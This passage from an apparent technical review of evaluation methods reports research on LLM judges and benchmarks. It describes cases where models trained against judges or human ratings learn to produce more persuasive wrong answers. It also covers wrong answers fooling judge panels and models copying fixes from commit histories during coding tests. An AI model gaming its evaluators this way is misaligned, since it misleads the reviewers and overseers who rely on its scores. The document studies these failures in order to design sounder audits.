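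A test set that grows in this way is a development set, because the person writing the prompt sees every case. Its growth also makes scores hard to compare over time. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a compromise where about 65% of the cases stay fixed between evaluation cycles and the rest change with the field. The evaluators lock the fixed part before each run and keep the test set secret.

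These user studies show that practitioners' criteria can change within 40 minutes, which is a plausible cause of calcification. They can't establish how common the problem is in live products or how quickly it develops. Five of nine participants is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 21% to 86% of practitioners, and the participants had volunteered in response to a post about validating evaluators. Neither study followed a deployed system or measured how much damage an outdated rubric does after six months.

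### When outputs persuade the reviewers

Human labels can also be wrong in ways that optimisation makes worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward that imitates human ratings. For two tasks with known answers, they had people check outputs from before and after this training.

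In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, all native English speakers with experience of such work, had three minutes per question. In the second task, ten experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions. Reviewers earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were checking. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences.

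| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Reviewers' error rate | Reviewers' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming | 14 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Approval rose while correctness barely improved. In the first row, the reviewers ended up wrong more than half the time. The programmers had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But wrong programs passed those tests more often and were harder to read. In the reading task, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer.

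However, the cause of these results is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, may explain much of the finding. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary RLHF. They are better evidence that wrong outputs can fool careful people under time pressure, whatever produced them.

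An evaluation loop could also lead to such outputs, especially if the team tunes its judge to match reviewers who make systematic mistakes. Suppose 23% of the support assistant's answers are bad, and the reviewers' false-positive rate rises from 30% to 48%, as the programmers' did. The human pass rate would then rise by about four points even though the answers had not improved.

Wen and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. The second was to reward true correctness instead of imitated human ratings. On 160 of the questions, this improved correctness and raised the reviewers' false-positive rate much less. The bugs could affect this comparison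 too, but the result fits the case for anchors, because persuading reviewers does not raise a model's score when its output is graded against known answers.

More time may also help, although the experiment did not vary the time limit. The reading task's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no limit. For the support assistant, it would be sensible to check a few answers in each audit slowly against the help pages and order records, then compare those labels with the quick ones.

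### When reviewers see the judge's verdict first

A judge's verdict can also influence a reviewer, so the audit hides it. The direct evidence for this precaution is weak. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* recounts an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people watched a wheel of fortune land on 10 or 65 before estimating what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Their estimates were 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. A judge's verdict is relevant to the question, so it might influence reviewers more than a random number does. But the paper's own experiment used LLM judges, so it can't establish how much human reviewers would defer to a judge's verdict.

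One of Lee and Kahng's participants found the built-in judge helpful but worried that some users would stop thinking for themselves. After a training phase, Wen and colleagues dismissed some recruits for blindly agreeing with the model's arguments, so the published error rates come from the more careful reviewers.

In the EvalGen study, participants saw a table of verdicts on outputs they had not graded. Only one went through it row by row, while the others mostly looked at the outputs that a check had rejected. Like reviewing only the failed cases in a holdout, this finds unfair rejections but misses bad outputs that the check accepted.

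Deference would also make the judge's false-positive rate look too low. Suppose an audit contains 40 bad answers and the judge accepted 12 of them, a false-positive rate of 30%. If reviewers see the judge's verdicts and accept four of those 12 because the judge did, the audit will record only 36 bad answers, of which the judge accepted eight, and the measured rate will fall to 22%.

Lee and Kahng suggest showing the judge's confidence or requiring human oversight at certain steps, but they tested neither. A team that wants to save time by showing reviewers the judge's verdicts can measure how this affects them by hiding the verdict on a random half of the answers and comparing how often reviewers agree with the judge in each half. If agreement is clearly higher when the verdict is visible, only the hidden half can serve as an independent check on the judge.

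## Experiments that optimise a system against its judge

Optimisation can make wrong answers more convincing to both LLM judges and human reviewers. LLM judges are easier to test than human reviewers because they can score thousands of answers to questions with known solutions.

Researchers first studied this problem in the reward models that imitate human ratings in RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) tracked a reward model's score alongside a separate measure of true reward. As optimisation continued, the score kept rising, while true reward rose at first and then fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2024) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined several reward models, which reduced the exploitation but did not end it.

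Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar test on LLM judges from different model families.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

The main experiment used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with whole-number answers. The same model answered the problems and judged the answers. Each round had four steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
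2. It judged each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. For each question, a program paired an accepted answer with a rejected one.
4. The program trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

Zhou then scored the model on 1,319 separate test questions, using both the judge's verdicts and a program that compared each final number with the known answer. Zhou calls the program's check a hidden anchor because the known answers never appeared in a prompt or influenced the training, which also makes it a holdout.

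The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy still did not clearly improve.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made the judge more lenient, so Zhou had the original judge score answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average, with tidy reasoning and faulty arithmetic.

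In another control, Zhou kept the training method and data but rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge approved. The gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

### How large the gap can become

If θ is the true accuracy, the difference between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

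gap = (1 − θ) × FPR − θ × (1 − TPR)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. Since the FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − θ. This limit follows from arithmetic alone, and the experiments show how close to it optimisation can push the gap.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
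|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3 4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

To keep accuracy low and leave room for exploitation, Zhou suppressed reasoning by switching off the model's thinking mode and requiring a fixed answer format. The gap was much smaller when reasoning was allowed. On the factual questions, which came from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the judge slightly underrated the model.

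The support assistant gives 77% good answers, so its judge's score can be at most 23 points too high. If the judge came to accept every bad answer but still rejected 5% of good ones, the score would be about 19 points too high. The error can be larger in a weak category than in the overall average. If only 40% of the answers about refund disputes are good, the score for that category could be up to 60 points too high.

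Zhou also proposes a quick risk score for ranking systems before optimisation, calculated by multiplying the judge's FPR by the share of wrong answers. The score is about 0.51 for Qwen3 4B with reasoning suppressed and 0.07 for the support assistant. A low starting FPR gives limited reassurance, though. The original 8B judge was the strictest of the three that Zhou tested this way, with an FPR of 0.44, yet after training it accepted 93% of the wrong answers.

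### Other judges accept the same wrong answers

If the model had learned only the quirks of its own judge, a different judge would have rejected the new wrong answers. Zhou used four other judges, which had taken no part in the training, to score the 4B model's answers. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise in points |
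|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in the training | 65.1 | 90.6 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimous | 43.8 | 55.2 | 11.4 |

In the most conservative run, the unanimous panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. It would have accepted 47% if the three judges had erred independently. Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges made little difference. The panel's average over all three runs was 65%.

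The rises give a rough idea of how much an audit judge could detect. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) defines λ as the share of the selecting judge's bias that an audit judge repeats. An audit overstates the true gain by λ times the growth in that bias, so it is right on average when λ is 0 and repeats the whole error when λ is 1. Dividing each judge's rise by the training judge's rise gives a λ of about 0.97 for Qwen3 8B, 0.77 for Qwen3 14B, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. On these figures, changing the model family helped more than choosing a larger model from the same family. Gemma's figure may be too low, because Gemma already accepted 76% of wrong answers and had less room to rise.

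A different model can also act as the judge. When Zhou trained Qwen3 4B against Llama's verdicts, the score after training was 40 points too high, compared with 61 points on the same 128 test questions when the model judged itself.

Training against the unanimous panel did not solve the problem either. On the 128 questions, the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%, so the model had apparently learned something that gets judges in general to accept wrong answers.

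### Why a voting rule cannot remove a shared blind spot

Zhou's proof assumes that every judge responds to one shared signal, how plausible an answer looks, and that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises. It also assumes that the judges' decisions are otherwise independent.

The proof covers every monotone voting rule, meaning any rule where an extra vote to accept cannot cause a rejection. Majority, unanimity and an average with a cut-off are all monotone. Under any such rule, a more plausible wrong answer is at least as likely to pass as a less plausible one. If every judge is almost certain to accept the most plausible wrong answers, the panel is almost certain to accept them too.

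Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of clumsy wrong answers and 95% of polished ones:

| Rule | Clumsy wrong answers accepted | Polished wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 95% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 99% |
| All three | 3% | 86% |

A team that tests the unanimous panel on ordinary mistakes will find it excellent, because most of those mistakes are clumsy. The optimiser then produces more polished mistakes, and the panel accepts most of them.

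The same reasoning applies when judges are assigned at random, because if every judge's chance of accepting an answer approaches 100%, so does the average across judges.

The result depends on the judges assessing only how plausible an answer is. If one judge looks up the order record and rejects any answer with the wrong delivery date, a unanimity rule will block that error however polished the answer is. Zhou makes the same exception for a judge that rejects every plausible wrong answer the system can produce. Adding a judge with different evidence can therefore block errors that would get past another reader of the same text.

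### Making the judge answer first

Zhou next tried to make the judge rely on its own solution. Telling it to solve the problem before scoring, and to reject when unsure, left its FPR at 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the candidate as correct only if the two answers matched. The FPR fell to 0.012, although the judge could see the candidate's answer throughout.

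The second figure comes from the 128-question set, where it represents only about one wrong answer, but a larger test supports it. On all 1,319 questions, Zhou hid the candidate's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

A judge that works out its own answer independently accepts a wrong one only when it makes the same mistake. Its FPR therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the questions that the system got wrong, which was about 0.07 here. The actual FPR was 0.719, so if the judge followed its instructions, the candidate's answer must have influenced the judge's own solution. Zhou converts the excess of 0.649 into information with the formula 2 × 0.649², which gives at least 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, passing from the candidate's answer to the judge's.

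The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the order of the steps, because the successful version also replaced the judge's freely chosen score with an exact match, which may account for some of the improvement.

The judge also had a large advantage over the system. It could solve 93% of the problems, while the same model with its reasoning suppressed answered 21% correctly. A product team can't count on such an advantage if its assistant already runs on the best model it can afford.

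When Zhou used the hidden-answer check as the training reward, the check accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented false gains, but accuracy stayed about the same.

This method works only when the judge can state the answer in advance. For the support assistant, a judge could write down the delivery date and the refund rule before reading the reply. Specifying the right tone for an angry customer would be harder. Zhou suggested setting a rubric first for such tasks, but did not test this.

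### The same gap without training

A prompt loop selects among candidates and doesn't change the model's weights, so another of Zhou's experiments resembles it more closely. Qwen3 1.7B wrote and judged 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and hidden unit tests checked whether they worked. With one program per problem, the share the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the judge chose among 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

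A larger judge, Qwen3 8B, reduced the gap to 0.38 on the same programs. Making it write its own solution first reduced the gap to 0.23. The same step made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A 14B judge brought no clear further improvement.

The judge's prompt also had a large effect. Llama's gap was −0.11 with a strict prompt and 0.72 with a lenient one on the same programs. A team that rotates models but lets the prompts vary in strictness could therefore mistake the effect of a new prompt for a change in quality.

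A system does not always exploit its judge, even when it could. Zhou repeated the full maths experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both the system and the judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no clear change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a loop is safe.

All these models are small, and the largest effects come from maths problems with suppressed reasoning. Every task also has answers that a program can check, which much customer support lacks. The experiments show that a loop can exploit its judge and that the errors can transfer to other judges, but they can't show how often this happens in products.

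Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed 114 studies of systems that improve themselves, 90 of which describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Only 26 of those 90 report results that could reveal a difference between the development score and an outside check. In 22 of the 26, at least some of the development gain did not carry over to the outside check. The proportion is probably lower for loops in general, because researchers who suspect a problem have more reason to report both scores. Some cases concern a baseline or a rejected candidate instead of the proposed method. The counts are approximate because an LLM did the first round of coding and people checked only part of it.

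### When self-judging works

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had more success with a model's own judgments in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A fixed copy of the model judged the solutions, and a program checked them separately.

The researchers tried four prompts for the judge, and the model learned to exploit three of them during training. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge's scores stayed close to the program's, and performance rose by about 20%, similar to the gain from training on the program's verdicts.

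Countdown solutions are easy to check because the judge only has to work out a short sum and compare it with the target, whereas checking a GSM8K answer means solving most of the problem. Simonds and colleagues also showed the judge only the proposed solution, without the explanation, while Zhou's judge saw the model's reasoning. Hiding the explanation gives the model one less way to persuade the judge, and has no downside when the judge can check the solution without it.

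A judge can also be useful when it is weaker than the system. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 42% on problems from an integration contest, as the judge to train a model that initially scored 50%. The trained model reached 67%. In another integration experiment, the judge's false positive rate rose gradually while the model continued to improve, so a rising rate doesn't prove that all the progress is false.

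These results still support using anchors. All four Countdown prompts looked good early in training, and only the checking program revealed which three had failed.

### How far judges' errors overlap

The original LLM panel, from Verga and colleagues in 2024, used models from different families, which should reduce the effect of any one model's preference for its own outputs. But models from different families often make the same mistakes.

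Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

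Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the AI company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models make independent errors. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

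Kim and colleagues then used each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges underrated models stronger than themselves. They overrated weaker ones because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Making the judge answer first therefore doesn't stop it from accepting wrong answers that match its own. Suppose a judge is wrong on half of the questions that the system gets wrong, and on those questions their answers match 60% of the time. The judge will accept 30% of the system's wrong answers, even if it commits to its own answers before seeing them. The overlap may be smaller on open-ended questions, which allow a wider range of mistakes.

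Hossain and colleagues measured how much judges' errors overlap, using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On their main benchmark, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style.

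The overlap was greater among the best judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

Mixing open and leading judges does not always give better verdicts. Adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second benchmark, which covers safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A weak judge's mistakes differ from a much better judge's partly because it makes more of them, and most disagreements between the two will be the weak judge's errors.

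Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, which apply a rubric faster and more cheaply than LLM judges. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more reasoning. The paper lists possible causes, including overly literal reading and conventions the rubric left unstated. It also mentions disagreement among the human raters, so some of the shared "errors" may be faults in the labels.

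A model that writes a system's training examples and then judges the results may reward its own style. This problem, called preference leakage, can also arise when the judge is only related to the model that wrote the examples, for example because they belong to the same family. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a possible case in a system called MASS, where one of two outside judges had also generated the practice tasks. The judges' scores rose, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. A prompt loop could have a similar problem if its optimiser and judge came from the same family. Before adding a judge, a team should therefore check which models wrote the system's training data and prompts.

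### Loops that change their own evaluator

Some loops improve the evaluator along with the system. This might keep the evaluator from becoming rigid, but it makes a rising score harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have become more lenient. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's review, 14 of the 90 self-improvement studies changed their own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those reported no fixed outside reference to control the changes.

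Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, do use one. Their system evolves a population of agents together with the evaluators that score them, in three repeated steps:

1. The evaluator stays fixed for a period while the search creates and scores new agents.
2. At the end of the period, a new evaluator can take over only if it does better on a fixed set of labelled cases, such as proofs with human grades.
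3. The search discards scores from the old evaluator and ranks the agents again.

The third step has a large effect. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking hardly changed after a replacement.

The study's strongest independent check is on coding, where the final test does not rely on an LLM judge. The evolved coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the coder produced by a search with a fixed evaluator. The search used the evolving reviewer alongside coding tests, so this result doesn't show that the reviewer could have replaced those tests.

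For mathematical proofs, the check is weaker. A panel of three LLM graders gave the best evolved prover 4.33 out of 7 and a hand-engineered system 4.07, a difference well within the margin of error. One of the graders came from the same search as the prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the hand-engineered system 4.08. The published averages imply that this grader rated the evolved prover almost a point above the hand-engineered system. Human grades had helped to choose a good grader, but they did not prevent it from favouring the prover from its own search.

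In the paper-writing experiment, the evolved writer kept its advantage when the search's own reviewer was excluded. The other three LLM reviewers accepted an average of 42% of its papers, compared with 26% for a writer from a fixed-evaluator search of similar cost. But no human reviewed the papers. The search had also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. This brought the acceptance rates for AI and human papers closer, but equal rates are fair only if the papers are equally good.

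In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues test their metric on hidden items and also use other checks. The metric combines small detectors that each look for a particular fault. When they removed the safeguards based on its ten reference items, the metric collapsed into a detector that measured nothing useful.

The researchers compared their loop with one that used known answers or the best available rubric. Across programming, database queries and report writing, their loop achieved 88% to 110% of the other loop's improvement on held-out cases. The system still learned to exploit the rubric for reports. An independent judge exposed this, and the researchers repaired the metric by adding or changing one detector. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. This is a useful example of an audit judge catching a problem,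 but the evidence that the repair worked for reports also comes from an LLM.

*DecoEvo* takes a different precaution by ignoring the system's total score when it revises the rubric, since a loop could otherwise appear to make progress by choosing an easier rubric. Instead, it checks whether the rubric covers the task's requirements and can tell answers apart. The final check is each benchmark's official evaluation, on which the method improved the average by 2.8% to 5.0% over an earlier method. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) and *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* go further and use no known answers inside the loop. An outside check on the finished system is especially important for them, because nothing inside the loop can reveal an error shared by the system and its evaluator.

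None of these experiments compares scheduled rotation with an otherwise identical loop that keeps one judge. The Red Queen system comes closest, but it replaces an evaluator only when it finds a better one and also discards old scores, so its results can't isolate the effect of changing judges. Zhou didn't test rotation over time either. The direct evidence on panels and the transfer of errors suggests that a new judge would catch some exploitation, particularly if it came from another model family, but would accept many of the same wrong answers.

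## What public benchmarks with hidden test sets show

Laboratory experiments can show that a loop is able to exploit its evaluator, but they last only a few rounds, whereas developers have tried for years to raise their scores on some public benchmarks. Where an organiser kept some cases hidden or later collected new ones, comparing scores on those cases with scores on the public ones shows how much of the apparent progress was real.

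### Years of reuse on Kaggle

Each Kaggle competition has a test set whose labels the contestants never see. Kaggle divides it at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for every case without knowing which part it belongs to, and Kaggle immediately shows them their public score. It reveals the private scores, which determine the winner, only at the end. A contestant who has overfitted to the public cases should do worse on the private ones.

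In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 34 of these, the score was the percentage of correct predictions. Public scores closely tracked private ones in 33 of the 34, and the organisers of the other competition confirmed that its public and private test data were not properly comparable.

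Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. The table covers two of the largest competitions. Its fourth column estimates how much one contestant could have gained with the same number of submissions by using Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack on yes-or-no questions.

| Competition | Submissions | Public cases | Possible false gain | Actual gap among the leaders |
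|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 14 points | About 1 point |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 44 points | About 1 point, with private scores higher |

There was probably still some overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large the gaps would be if the cases were divided at random, and found more large gaps than expected, especially among the leaders. They concluded that some competitions had mild overfitting, but not enough to change the overall results.

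Researchers have suggested several reasons why the damage was so small. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that similarity between models limits it. If contestants' models make mostly the same predictions, a thousand submissions provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances to get lucky. Another explanation, for tasks with many possible labels, is that a random guess is less likely to be right. Bertran and colleagues' explanation, that successful strategies are simple, would also apply.

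The Kaggle result is less reassuring for small test sets. Five of the 34 competitions had larger average gaps between public and private scores, and Roelofs and colleagues treated them as outliers. Except for one whose public and private sets didn't match, these competitions all had very little data. One had a public set of 90 cases, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and another used brain recordings from only seven people. The gaps shrank among the best submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues did not attribute them to overfitting. They tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test cases. The support assistant's 400-case holdout is closer in size to the outliers' test sets than to those of a typical competition.

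A small private set also makes overfitting hard to detect. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a search benchmark whose public leaderboard used 5,793 queries. The system that led this leaderboard came third or fourth on average on 45 private queries, depending on the measure. It may have overfitted or been slightly lucky on the public queries, but 45 queries are too few to tell which.

### A new test set for ImageNet

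The image-recognition benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had no unused private test data, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. The new sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

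A drop like this could come from chance, from overfitting to the old images, or from a difference between the old and new images. Chance could explain only about 1 point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models came from more years of tuning on the same test, so overfitting should have made their progress look smaller on the new images. Instead, their lead over older models grew. On ImageNet, the relationship was approximately

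new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percentage points. A model that scored 80% on the old images instead of 70% would score 68.6% instead of 57.5% on the new ones, a lead of 11.1 points.

The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, the models nearly matched their original scores. The argument can't rule out overfitting that affected old and new models equally, but it is hard to see why early models would have overfit as much as later ones.

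Absolute scores therefore changed much more than rankings did. This is a reason for product teams to run a reference version on every new holdout. The stable ranking is less helpful for choosing between close candidates. The model ranked first on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the model ranked fourth came first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test. Most decisions late in an evaluation loop are between versions with scores about this close.

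The results surprised many researchers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports its authors' deep surprise that years of benchmark reuse had done so little damage. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), however, warns that contestants can easily adapt their models to a public leaderboard.

### Leaked answers, repeated selection and unequal access

Kaggle hides its labels and gives every contestant the same kind of feedback. Benchmarks for language models often lack one or both of these protections, so a high score can mislead for three reasons:

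| Problem | How it raises the score | Would new cases help? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | The model saw the questions or solutions during training | Yes, until the new cases leak |
| Repeated selection | Developers try many versions and keep the one that scores best | Yes, if they do not use the new cases to choose |
| Unequal access | Some developers see more cases or get more attempts than their rivals | Only if everyone has the same access to them |

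*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) looked for the effects of leaked answers by testing models on GSM1k, a new set of problems resembling GSM8K, whose questions and answers were already public. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.8% on GSM8K and 89.5% on GSM1k, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 91.4% and 90.0%, and Mixtral 8x22B scored 76.7% and 74.8%. None of these differences was statistically significant, though some other models had larger gaps.

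A large gap between the old and new scores suggests that the old score was too high, but doesn't show why. The model may have memorised answers, trained on very similar questions, or been picked because it scored best of many versions on the old test. A small gap doesn't prove that the model never saw the answers, because a model that can already solve 90% of the problems has little to gain from seeing the answers.

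Chatbot Arena has no fixed answer key to leak, because users write their own questions and vote on the answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises it for letting a small group of companies test several models privately and publish the score of only the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most during the period studied.

In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the arena's Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its match-ups. A gain that large from picking the best of ten implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. If some of that variation reflects users' preferences, part of the gain is real. However, the researchers also submitted variants to the live arena and found that multiple submissions could bring an advantage even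 when the underlying models were identical.

New votes on a published model should gradually correct a lucky score, but they would not remove the advantage of having ten chances to find a version that voters like. Some of that advantage may come from the arena's particular users. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular there.

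A company can create the same problem internally if it lets one team submit ten prompts to the holdout and another team only one.

### Why OpenAI abandoned two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Its tasks come from issues that programmers resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of the problem and the code before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, then selected 500 for a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified.

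Models can't see SWE-bench Verified's tests during an evaluation, but the projects and the original fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported evidence of leaked answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini did this for one task when given only its identification number.

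This is strong evidence of exposure, but it can't show how many points the exposure added. OpenAI also reported evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen.

The tests were faulty too. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and could reject other correct solutions. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests checked for a function called `get_annotation`, but the description did not give that name, so a working solution that used a different one would fail.

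These faults make leaked answers more useful, because a model exposed to the original fix may reproduce the required name. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, had serious faults. If no model could solve these without leaked answers, the highest score possible without them would be about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so much of any further improvement could have come from exposure to the answers.

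OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were classified as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

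An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it also includes tasks whose tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark.

Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken, which leaves 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. The February audit was less likely to find faults that raise scores because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

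Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. A support assistant could do something similar if the holdout questions came from old tickets that its search tool covered. The team should remove those tickets from the search index before testing.

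### Wrong answers in a secret maths test

Hidden problems can have faulty answer keys too. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of difficult maths problems with short, definite answers. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, and nearly all are unpublished. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people check the benchmark thoroughly and released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

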